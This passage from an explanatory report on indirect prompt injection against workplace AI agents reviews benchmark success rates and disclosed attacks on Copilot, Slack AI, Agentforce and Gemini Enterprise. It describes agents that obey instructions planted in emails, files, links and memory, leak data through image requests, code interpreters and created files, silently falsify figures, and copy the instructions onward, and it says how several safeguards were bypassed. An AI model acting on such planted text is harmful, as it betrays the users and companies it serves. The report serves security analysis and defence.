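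This resembles a successful version of Eve's first attempt, because the planted messages contained a false fact rather than an order, but it differs in two important ways. First, the user had specifically sent the agent to Slack, and a human assistant might also have believed colleagues in two channels over a ticket that nobody had updated. Second, the agent had to submit a single answer, with a separate note for explanations. In one run that counted as a failure, the note mentioned that the ticketing system still showed the ticket as solved, so a user who read it would have seen the conflict.

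Other planted records were closer to instructions. A page in Confluence, a system for internal documents, claimed that one customer's open tickets were on hold and that nobody should count them. An agent that followed it would report no open tickets when there were three. Across the whole benchmark, agents followed planted records in 266 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer. Many tasks tested something else, such as whether the agent would report that a change had failed, so this figure is not an attack success rate.

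The simulated systems blocked and recorded every change the agents attempted, but let them read everything. The benchmark therefore tests what agents do with false records and provides little evidence about permission filtering.

### An insider in a shared workspace

The closest recent counterpart to Eve is the attacker in *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026), a colleague who can create files in shared folders but cannot open the victim's protected material. The agent does banking, law and consulting tasks for the victim in a simulated workspace with email, chat, calendars and 115 to 328 files.

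Yang and colleagues recorded separately whether the agent read the planted text and whether it then followed the instructions in it. When the text was in place before the task began, agents read it in 89% of runs and carried out the attack in 23%, on average across twelve models. Most failed attacks failed because the agent read the text but did not act on it, and models varied widely in how often this happened.

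The attacks mostly aimed to reveal confidential information, which the main ConfusedPilot tests did not attempt. Agents often refused to send it to an outside email address or web link, but they were much more willing to put it in a shared folder or calendar entry, where the attacker, as a colleague, could read it. They tended to treat this as ordinary office work, even when the colleague had no right to the information.

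The victim might not notice either. Agents still scored an average of 0.78 out of 1 on their assigned work, and in many successful attacks the finished document was good. Bob could have compared Eve's figures with Alice's, but someone who receives a sound legal memo has little reason to check what else the agent saved.

For the 23% figure, Yang and colleagues gave the attacker three or four keywords from the task, which a coworker could plausibly pick up at work. They ran each attack only once on each model, so the results don't show how much outcomes vary between runs. The study confirms that a coworker with ordinary sharing rights can still mislead some current agents, though on average the attack failed far more often than it worked.

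### What remains after someone deletes the file

The delays in Copilot's index lasted minutes at most, but false information can survive much longer if someone copies it. In ConfusedPilot, Bob might paste Copilot's answer into a planning document and share it. The company then has a second file containing Eve's false figures, this one written in good faith by a senior executive. Even if Eve deletes her report, Copilot can still find the figures in Bob's document. If Copilot's answer also left out its source, nobody could easily trace the figures back to Eve.

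RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested part of this chain by suppressing Alice's report and later deleting Eve's. They did not measure how far the false figures would spread through a company. Unless Bob also copied the text addressed to Copilot, his document would contain only the false facts, so Copilot might go back to showing both versions. The harm would then depend on whether his colleagues trusted his document more than Alice's.

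An agent's software can copy a document's content into stored prompts and summaries. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over time, points out that the document's influence remains there after it is removed from the index. The index may record which document each passage came from, but the software often loses that information when it condenses several passages into one summary. An administrator who deletes the original then has no list of what else to delete.

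Planted text can also survive in an agent's long-term memory. Microsoft says the memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot consists of saved facts that persist across sessions, and warns that anyone who inserted one would have a lasting influence on the user's later conversations. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classes this as a stronger form of persistence than a poisoned file, because text in memory can also affect answers to unrelated questions.

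*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed agents a planted rule, removed its source, and then tested whether the rule still affected an ordinary task in a new session. In one example, an imported note names a different company as the recipient of future expense payments. After the note is removed, the agent still names the wrong company when the user asks for a routine expense summary.

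In cases where the agent had saved the rule, it applied the rule to the later task 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the agent and model. In more than half of these cases, it also completed the task with no visible sign of trouble. The first task asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made it more likely to save the rule. The models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer current.

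In a smaller test that counted every case, an agent using the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 read planted text on a web page and favoured the attacker's choice in a later session 42.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% after a clean page. In another test, GPT-5 initially applied 70% of its saved rules and still applied 60% after four unrelated work sessions.

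## How often current models obey instructions planted in what they read

The models in the APEX-Harm tests varied widely in how often they followed planted text. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark covering 22 models in November 2026, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of runs on the most resistant model and 91.4% on the least resistant.

### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor added hostile content to tasks from GDPval, a set that OpenAI published in 2025. The tasks are long pieces of professional office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks try to steal data, install ransomware or change systems without permission. Each model attempted each case five times, and fixed rules determined whether the attack had succeeded.

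| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

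Across the original 21 models, attacks succeeded in an average of 34.9% of cases. This average excludes Gemini 4 Carbon and weights the 21 models equally, regardless of how many companies use each one. The rate for the model a company's own agent runs on is therefore more relevant to that company than the average.

Newer models usually obeyed planted instructions less often than older ones from the same developer. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7. But Moonshot's rose from 31.4% with Kimi K3 to 50.0% with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will make its agent safer.

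Differences in rank between neighbouring models mean little, because their intervals overlap. All the published percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 210, which suggests 42 cases with five runs each. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% is five successful attacks. The intervals are about as wide as they would be for 210 independent runs, but runs of the same case probably give similar results, so the true uncertainty is likely larger.

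PromptArmor sells security services, and it modelled the test cases on real attacks supplied by its own threat-intelligence team. It also advertises high attack success rates against leading models as one of the benchmark's strengths. The results are therefore better evidence of what a well-informed attacker could achieve than of what a typical poisoned document would do. All models ran at medium reasoning effort, and the rates might differ at other settings.

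### Why other tests give different rates

*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as enterprise agents and found much worse results. Every frontier model failed in most of the 147 hostile scenarios, which covered seven kinds of work in seven industries. Alice, which published the benchmark, sells AI security. The study used different attacks and came out in August, before several of the models at the top of PromptArmor's list.

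Some of the gap could also come from whether researchers report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1, includes a coding test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against another Claude model, Opus 5, 2.68% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or 68%.

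Measured success rates also depend on what counts as a success. *Your AI agent can be compromised*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Gray Swan counted an attack only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user. An agent that sent a confidential file to a stranger and mentioned this in its answer would have counted as resisting the attack. The business using the agent would still have lost the file, although someone might have noticed sooner.

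The 3% is also an average over attempts by people competing for $40,000 in prizes, who could learn from each failure and try again. It includes both early experiments and polished attacks, so it isn't the chance that any particular planted document would work.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, October 2026) tests 14 models with an adaptive method that isolates individual variables, which helps researchers find out what makes an attack work. Its rates depend on which variable they change and how far the attacker may adapt, so they are not directly comparable with PromptArmor's rates for complete office tasks.

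### The AIRQ review of 100 agents

Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ) assessed 100 commercial and publicly available agents in the second quarter of 2026, using public evidence from vendors' documentation, published vulnerabilities and independent research. It produced one of the most widely reported figures of the year, but it did not measure how often attacks succeed. According to Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls*, each agent was scored on its documented default configuration. A company that has changed those settings may therefore have a safer or more dangerous agent than the score suggests.

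The scores cover an agent's attack surface (how easily someone can compromise it), its blast radius (how much damage it could then do) and its defence controls (the protections that reduce the risk). According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an agent's quadrant depends on its attack surface and its defences.

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) claimed in its full headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". The article explains that this 11% were in the "Fortified Leaders" quadrant, which combines a large attack surface with strong defences. An agent can fall outside that quadrant just because its attack surface is small, so the other 89% did not all fail a test.

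Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes the main finding more carefully, saying that nearly all the agents met the conditions for one hostile document to take them over. *Only 11% of production AI agents pass security tests*, a summary on dev.to, puts the figure at 98%. These agents could read private data, took in untrusted content and could take actions that reached the outside world. An agent can meet all three conditions and still ignore almost every planted instruction, so the 98% does not contradict Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4%.

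Adversa AI, an AI security company, led the review, although press reports called the review independent. Contributors and reviewers came from other organisations, including NIST and Cisco. The review is useful for comparing how companies' agents are set up, but a buyer would still need an attack test to learn how the underlying model behaves.

### What the developers report

Developers publish their own injection results when they release models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes that score to OpenAI and dates it to October. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 2.9% succeeded. PromptArmor's 7.6% is for a different OpenAI model and different attacks, so the two figures do not conflict.

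Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives much more detail, with results from several tests of the same model. Fable 5.1 is the version before the one on PromptArmor's leaderboard. The figures below are for Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's additional screening for injected instructions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacks used | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
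|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed set from public contests | 0.1% | Not given |
| Operating a computer | Automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | Attacks developed on an older Claude model, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Coding | Automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding | Stronger automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

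Only the first test allows comparison with other developers' models. Gray Swan developed it with partners that included the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, and then ran it. It contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of finding an attack that worked on Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance on Opus 5. The chance was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

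Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when the model was operating a computer through its screen, where the attack success rate at 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate was 0.0% in tool-calling scenarios, which are closest to how Priya's agent works.

Part of the variation in the table arises because Anthropic's products can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a safety filter detects that it might involve hacking. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. All the successful attacks in the second coding test were also on requests handled by Opus 4.8.

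Fable 5.1 is not immune, since attacks sometimes succeeded against it directly in other tests. The filter may also have diverted the requests with the most dangerous content, leaving Fable 5.1 with easier ones. For a company, though, the result for the whole product matters more than the result for Fable 5.1 alone.

### Why fixed tests can understate the risk

A fixed test uses attacks prepared in advance. Developers can make a model more resistant to those attacks, or to similar ones, without making it resistant to new ones. Attackers can also change their approach when an attack fails.

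Anthropic's two coding tests show how much an attacker's training can affect the results. Both tests used the same 40 scenarios, but Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on a more varied set of attacks. The attack success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5, and from 0.3% to 19.47% against Claude Sonnet 5. The models had not changed, so the earlier low rates partly reflected a weaker attacker. Opus 5 also did better than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but worse against the second.

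Models that people attacked during the original contests usually do worse on the Gray Swan benchmark, because contestants tailored many attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not contest targets. This makes the comparison between developers fairer, but the 0.1% result for Fable 5.1 covers only attacks developed against other models. Someone who set out to attack Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

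Adaptive tests can overstate the risk. Gray Swan trained both coding attackers on the scenarios it then used in the test, and gave each 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. It calls the stronger attacker a stress test and does not expect real attackers to have the same advantages. An insider such as Priya's contractor would fall somewhere between the test attackers and a typical outsider, because they would know something about the company's suppliers and projects but probably couldn't see the agent's responses.

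Attack success also depends on the type of task. In the computer-operation test, an automated attacker also had 200 attempts per scenario, but only two of its 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The 56.87% rate therefore applies only to coding tasks and that attacker, and cannot be used to predict how often an agent would follow instructions in a supplier's invoice.

### What a low rate means over many encounters

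Even a low rate can add up if an agent keeps encountering poisoned documents. Suppose it follows the planted instructions in each one with probability *p*, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that it resists all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to three of the measured rates.

| Success rate per encounter | 10 encounters | 50 encounters | 500 encounters |
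|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark) | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 2.4% (Gemini 4 Carbon, FrontierBreach) | 22% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 10% (Claude Fable 5.2, FrontierBreach) | 65% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

These results are very sensitive to errors in *p*. The interval around Gemini 4 Carbon's rate runs from 0.2% to 4.6%, so the chance of at least one success in 50 encounters could be anywhere from about 10% to 91%.

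Encounters are also much rarer than the questions employees ask. Every case in these benchmarks contains an attack, whereas most ordinary questions retrieve nothing hostile. If a company's agents answer 500,000 questions a year and one in 10,000 brings a poisoned document into the model's input, there will be 50 encounters a year. If the share is one in a million, there will be one every two years on average. The benchmarks estimate *p* but don't measure this share.

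Encounters may not be independent either. If each attempt independently had a 2.68% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in 99.6% of scenarios, or practically all 40 in Anthropic's first coding test. Against Opus 5, the attacker succeeded in only 27 of the 40 and failed in all 200 attempts in each of the others. In the computer-operation test, all five successful attempts against Opus 5 happened in one of the 14 scenarios.

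When the success rate varies between situations and the attacker keeps trying in the same one, the formula overstates the average chance of a success. If *p* is the rate in a particular situation, *p̄* is the average rate and E denotes an average over situations, then

E[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ⁿ

This holds because each additional attempt raises the chance of at least one success by less than the one before. In an extreme case, the five successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon might all have come from one of the 42 test cases. An attack would then succeed at the first encounter against a company whose work resembled that case, while any other company would be safe from these attacks however often it met them. If each encounter is instead drawn independently from the whole range of situations, the formula works with the average rate.

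Suppose 50 questions from Priya's colleagues all retrieve the contractor's document. This is closer to one attack repeated 50 times than to 50 separate attacks. At an average success rate of 2.4%, the expected number of successes is 50 × 0.024 = 1.2, whether or not the encounters are independent. But if they are closely linked, the text is likely either to almost never work or to work on many employees. In Anthropic's example of the second outcome, an attacker sends an email to a thousand inboxes and it misleads every agent asked to summarise them.

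Repeated attacks can distort the tests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that a larger collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times. In the research Zorz describes, training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A developer therefore needs to know how many distinct weaknesses its testers have found, as well as how many attempts succeeded.

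### How much damage a success does

The expected loss over *n* encounters is *n* × *p* × *L*, where *p* is the attack success rate and *L* is the average loss from a successful attack. These tests estimate *p* but mostly don't measure *L*. They use artificial environments, so nobody loses real money or secrets, and a pass-or-fail check counts the theft of one harmless file the same as the theft of a whole customer database.

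Two sources give some indication of how much damage an attack could do. Anthropic's staff checked the successful attacks in its browser test by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. The test's 2.64% success rate is therefore less worrying than the same rate would be in a test where successful attacks stole payroll records. AIRQ's blast-radius score estimates potential damage, but the assessors based it on the agent's documented configuration, not on observed losses.

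The rates also cover only part of the integrity harm a poisoned document can do. A model that ignores planted instructions may still treat planted claims as true, such as those in the false Slack messages about a support ticket in Sadon and colleagues' test.

In Priya's case, attacks with the same success rate could cause very different losses. If the contractor's text gets a $100,000 invoice paid 50 days early, and the company could have earned 5% a year on the money, the loss is about $700. If the text gets the rival suppliers' quotations sent to the contractor, the company could pay higher prices throughout its next packaging contract.

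## Demonstrations against products in use

Security researchers have attacked agents that companies were already using, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack AI, Salesforce's Agentforce and Google's Gemini Enterprise. Benchmarks, by contrast, mostly run models inside software that researchers wrote for the test. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish after the vendor has fixed it. Many flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

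A successful demonstration proves that a real product could take the harmful action while the vendor's safeguards were running. If the vendor then releases a fix, that is good confirmation, because the vendor can examine its own system and has no reason to invent a flaw.

A demonstration doesn't give a success rate, because researchers work on a product until an attack succeeds and then publish what worked. In terms of the expected loss *n* × *p* × *L*, it shows that *p* was above zero for one product at one time. It doesn't measure *n*, because the researchers plant the item themselves, or *L*, because no company loses anything in the test.

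### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could get internal data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. They describe the flaw, which they called EchoLeak, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

The email could come from any address, and the employee didn't have to open it. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own material and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included an image, which her browser tried to load automatically, and the request for the image carried internal data to the researchers' server. Reddy and Gujral note that she would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. Copilot could not send email itself at the time, so the attack relied on the display of its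 answer to get the data out.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything, but she does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various subjects, but doesn't say how often.

The attack could take anything in the model's input, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. It could not take material that the employee was entitled to read but that was not in the input. If Priya had asked about the packaging supplier's payment terms, the contract would have been at risk, but the rival quotations would have been safe unless Copilot had fetched them too. But the poisoned email would have stayed in her mailbox, and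 Copilot could have retrieved it again when she later asked about the quotations.

Four of Microsoft's safeguards failed:

- a classifier meant to stop injected instructions from reaching the model
- a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers
- a browser rule that limited which sites the page could load images from
- the source references that should have shown the employee which items Copilot had used

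An accidental fault would be unlikely to get past all four safeguards, but an attacker can study them one at a time. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said his team spent about three months working out how Copilot operated (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Ravia adds that, as far as the team knew, company administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

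Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft attempted a repair in April, then found related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Gruss considered the wait very long for a flaw of this kind and attributed it partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new type of problem to them.

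Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the company's disclosure also stated that nobody had exploited the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3. Aim knew of no victims either. Microsoft runs the servers and is better placed than anyone to check, but its statement to Goldman doesn't explain how it checked. Ravia thinks any company using Copilot was very likely at risk before the fix, but a company could have been at risk without losing data.

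Some of the wider claims about EchoLeak are overstated. Ravia says it completely compromised Copilot's "data integrity", but the attack he demonstrates steals data, which harms confidentiality rather than integrity. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then, but the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's narrower claim is easier to defend. He argues that earlier demonstrations needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious item, or could extract only limited kinds of data, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction.

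Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data in its input without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few rights that uses the rights of a more privileged one, which is essentially Hardy's confused deputy. He thinks a message from outside the company should never be able to control what happens to data from inside it. Permission filtering has no such rule because it checks each item separately. Aim was selling a product to detect these violations, so it had a commercial interest in presenting them as a new category, but the comparison with Hardy's compiler holds regardless.

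### The Word document that copied itself

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated an attack on Copilot in Word that, unlike EchoLeak, didn't need a way to get data out of the company. He reported it to Microsoft in March 2026 and published it on 28 July, without the exact text he had planted. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes the attack.

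The planted Word document contained text hidden from human readers. When someone used Copilot to produce a report from the document, Copilot altered the figures, for example by halving them, and copied the hidden text into the report. If a colleague then used that report as a source, Copilot could alter the colleague's figures and copy the text again. Måløy calls this one of the first public demonstrations of an AI worm (a planted instruction that spreads itself) in the normal workflow of a widely used office suite.

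The attack required Copilot only to read one document and write another, which was the task the employee had given it. Closing every outbound channel would have stopped the thefts in EchoLeak, but it would not have protected the figures in the report Copilot wrote.

The copying also makes the false information harder to remove. In the ConfusedPilot experiment, deleting Eve's file would normally have removed her instructions, even if Bob had copied her false figures elsewhere. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot itself copied the instructions into reports, so an administrator who deleted the original document would still have to find every report made from it and every report made from those reports.

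How far such text would spread depends on two numbers. If people use Copilot to write *r* further documents from each affected file, and Copilot copies the hidden text with probability *s* each time, each affected file leads on average to

*R* = *r* × *s*

new ones. After *g* rounds, one original has led to an average of *R*ᵍ files in the latest round, assuming *r* and *s* stay the same. The number grows if *R* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. A report that people reuse twice spreads the text only if Copilot copies it more than half the time. With a template that people reuse 50 times, anything above 2% is enough. The demonstration shows that *s* was above zero, but not how large it was, and *r* would differ from one company to another.

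A partial repair can therefore be worthwhile. If it reduces *s* enough to bring *R* below 1, the text will stop spreading through the company, though Copilot may still occasionally follow it and falsify a report.

Microsoft made two repairs, but neither fixed the underlying flaw. The attack still worked 144 days after Måløy reported it, according to Constantin's article of 30 July. Microsoft repaired three other flaws in Copilot that autumn, but the press reports on those repairs don't mention the Word document, so they are not evidence that Microsoft has fixed this one.

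Constantin mentions that Copilot had 30 million paid seats by then, which roughly indicates how many people might have been exposed if they used Copilot in Word this way. It does not measure how many received a falsified report. Someone who compared the report with the source would notice that the figures had halved, but might miss a change of a few per cent.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email. The team had become Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the three as zero-click attacks.

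All three began in the same way as EchoLeak. An outsider sent an email, the employee left it unopened, and Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary question. It then followed the planted instructions and gathered confidential information that the employee was entitled to see. The attacks differed in how the data left the company:

| Outbound channel | What happened | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
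| Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in an isolated environment | A program sent the data straight to an outside server | 17 September 2026 |
| Files that Copilot created in OneDrive or SharePoint | Microsoft's background processing of the file passed the data on | 11 November 2026 |
| An image in Copilot's answer | The browser loaded the image, and Microsoft's Bing service passed the data on | 15 November 2026 |

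The repair dates come from Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

The leak through created files would have been especially hard for an employee to notice. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation with Copilot had ended, and nobody had to open the file. An employee who saw something odd in the answer and closed the chat would not have prevented the leak. A monitoring tool that covered only the conversation could also have missed the data leaving.

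Microsoft's documentation stated that the code interpreter's isolated environments had no network traffic in or out. A careful security manager who relied on it to list Copilot's outbound channels would have wrongly left out the interpreter. Antipov adds that agents built in Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, another Microsoft tool for making agents, can also use the interpreter, but nobody had confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

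Microsoft's protection against injected instructions also failed, and blocked none of the three attacks. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot would not carry out openly malicious instructions but could still treat planted ones as legitimate requests.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore took between four and just over seven weeks to repair the code interpreter, and about 12 to 16 weeks to repair each of the others. It made all three repairs on its own servers and told customers in its advisory that they didn't need to do anything. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. The introduction to Faisal's article attributes the statement about customers to Microsoft, but the body of the article and Antipov's report attribute it to Cato. The difference matters because Cato can't search the records of Microsoft's other customers.

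Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their evidence supports this conclusion for one weakness. About 14 months after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, Copilot still couldn't reliably distinguish an outsider's text from a legitimate instruction. The evidence doesn't show whether Copilot had become harder to attack. Microsoft had changed its defences in the meantime, and the researchers don't appear to have published how many attempts they needed in either year.

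The researchers also had better tools in 2026, when they directed AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests. If AI makes searching for flaws easier, researchers may find more of them in a product that is no less secure than before. But criminals can also use AI to search, so this offers companies little reassurance.

To get data out in early 2025, the EchoLeak researchers needed Copilot to display an answer. By the summer of 2026 Copilot could also create files and run code, and each ability provided another way to do so. Adding features to an agent can therefore increase the damage a planted email might do, even while the vendor makes the underlying model better at ignoring it.

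### SearchLeak

Researchers at Varonis, another data-security company, found a Copilot flaw called SearchLeak that could be exploited with a link instead of a poisoned document. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the attacker sent an employee a link to Microsoft's own website, with instructions for Copilot in the link itself. When the employee clicked it, the search feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise treated the instructions as her request. It searched her mailbox, and Bing passed the results to the researchers' server.

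Copilot could access the employee's email, calendar, meeting notes and any files she was allowed to open. Taler lists salary data, acquisition plans and earnings reports among the things an attacker might have taken. The demonstration took much less, only the title of an email, but that can still be serious because a title may contain a security code for logging in to another service.

The attack got past a step that should have made Copilot's output harmless before display, and past the browser rule on where images could come from. Ordinary phishing protection also missed the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address.

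SearchLeak left nothing in the company's files or mail for Copilot to retrieve, so neither scanning stored documents nor filtering retrieved text would have caught it. The theft would also have satisfied the proposed rule that every action an agent takes must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, because the employee had logged in and Copilot received the instructions as her request. A system would also have to check whether she had written the request herself.

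The employee could have prevented the theft in SearchLeak by not clicking, but in EchoLeak and ReLeak she could have prevented it only by giving up Copilot.

Varonis published the flaw on 15 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it. Its severity ratings differ. Taler writes that Microsoft rated it critical, the highest level. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 (medium) because the victim had to click. Both may be correct, since Microsoft publishes its own severity label alongside the CVSS score. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high) on the basis that the attack needed no user action, which doesn't fit Taler's description.

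These disagreements are a reason not to use severity scores to measure harm. A CVSS base score describes how someone could exploit a flaw and how serious the direct effects would be. It doesn't depend on whether anyone has exploited the flaw or how much a company would lose. Taler mentions no victims of SearchLeak.

The flaw also links the Copilot cases, because ReLeak's image attack used a similar route through Bing. Its instructions came by email, so no click was necessary. Attackers can therefore use a similar route out of the company even when they get their instructions in by quite different means.

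### Slack AI, Agentforce and Gemini Enterprise

In his interview with Goldman, Gruss worried that other companies' agents, including Salesforce's Agentforce, might have flaws like EchoLeak. Researchers had already demonstrated a related attack on Slack AI, and they later demonstrated others on Agentforce and Gemini Enterprise.

PromptArmor published an attack on Slack AI in August 2024. Slack AI answers questions using a company's Slack messages. The attacker, a member of the company's Slack workspace, posted instructions in a public channel. An employee then asked Slack AI for an access key she had stored in a private channel that the attacker could not access. Slack AI retrieved both her message and the attacker's, and answered with a link that would send the key to the attacker if she clicked it.

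Slack first replied that any member of a workspace can search its public channels and that this was the intended behaviour. Members do have that permission, but it gave the attacker no right to the employee's key. Slack later issued a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

In September 2025 the AI security company Noma Security reported an attack it called ForcedLeak on Salesforce's Agentforce. Many companies have a website form for potential customers, and Salesforce stores each response as a sales lead. An outsider could plant instructions in the form. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with that lead, the agent collected other customer records it could reach and sent them out through an image in its answer. A list of approved web addresses should have blocked this but didn't. Noma had told Salesforce about the attack in July, and on 8 September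 Salesforce began enforcing a stricter list of trusted addresses for its agents.

A company can't close this source to outsiders, because the form exists for them to fill in.

In December 2025, Noma described a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise under the name GeminiJack. The planted item could be a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee ran an ordinary search, the agent retrieved the item, looked through the email, calendar entries and documents available to it, and put what it found into an image request. Google responded by changing how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related product, handled retrieval.

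### Comparing the demonstrations

| Case | Who planted the instructions, and where | What the employee did | Harm shown | Vendor's response | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | A coworker, in a public channel | Asked for her stored key; had to click a link | Access key could leave the company | Called the behaviour intended, then issued a patch | No evidence of any, according to Slack |
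| EchoLeak, 2025 | An outsider, in an email | Asked Copilot a work question | Internal data left the company | First repair in April, full repair in May | None, according to Microsoft |
| Agentforce, 2025 | An outsider, in a web form | Asked the agent to deal with a sales lead | Customer records left the company | Enforced a stricter list of trusted addresses | None reported |
| Gemini Enterprise, 2025 | Someone able to share a document or send an invitation or email | Ran a search | Email, calendar and document contents left the company | Changed how retrieval worked | None reported |
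| SearchLeak, 2026 | An outsider, in a link | Clicked the link | An email title left the company | Repaired by June | None reported |
| Self-copying Word document, 2026 | The author of a source document | Used Copilot to write a report from it | False figures, and instructions copied into the report | Two repairs that left the flaw open in July | None reported |
| ReLeak, 2026 | An outsider, in an email | Asked Copilot a work question | Internal data left by three routes | Three repairs, September to November | None known to Cato |

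Four of the seven cases involve Copilot, but this doesn't mean that Copilot is less secure than its competitors. Its many users make it attractive to researchers, and Cato's team already knew it well from EchoLeak. A product with no published flaws may have received less attention. A fair comparison of vendors would require researchers to spend similar effort on each product and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones.

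The number of cases doesn't measure how common attacks are. All seven came from researchers, most of whom worked for companies that sell security products and benefit from publicity about new flaws. Vendors repaired most of the flaws before publication, so criminals who learned of those flaws from the reports were too late to use them.

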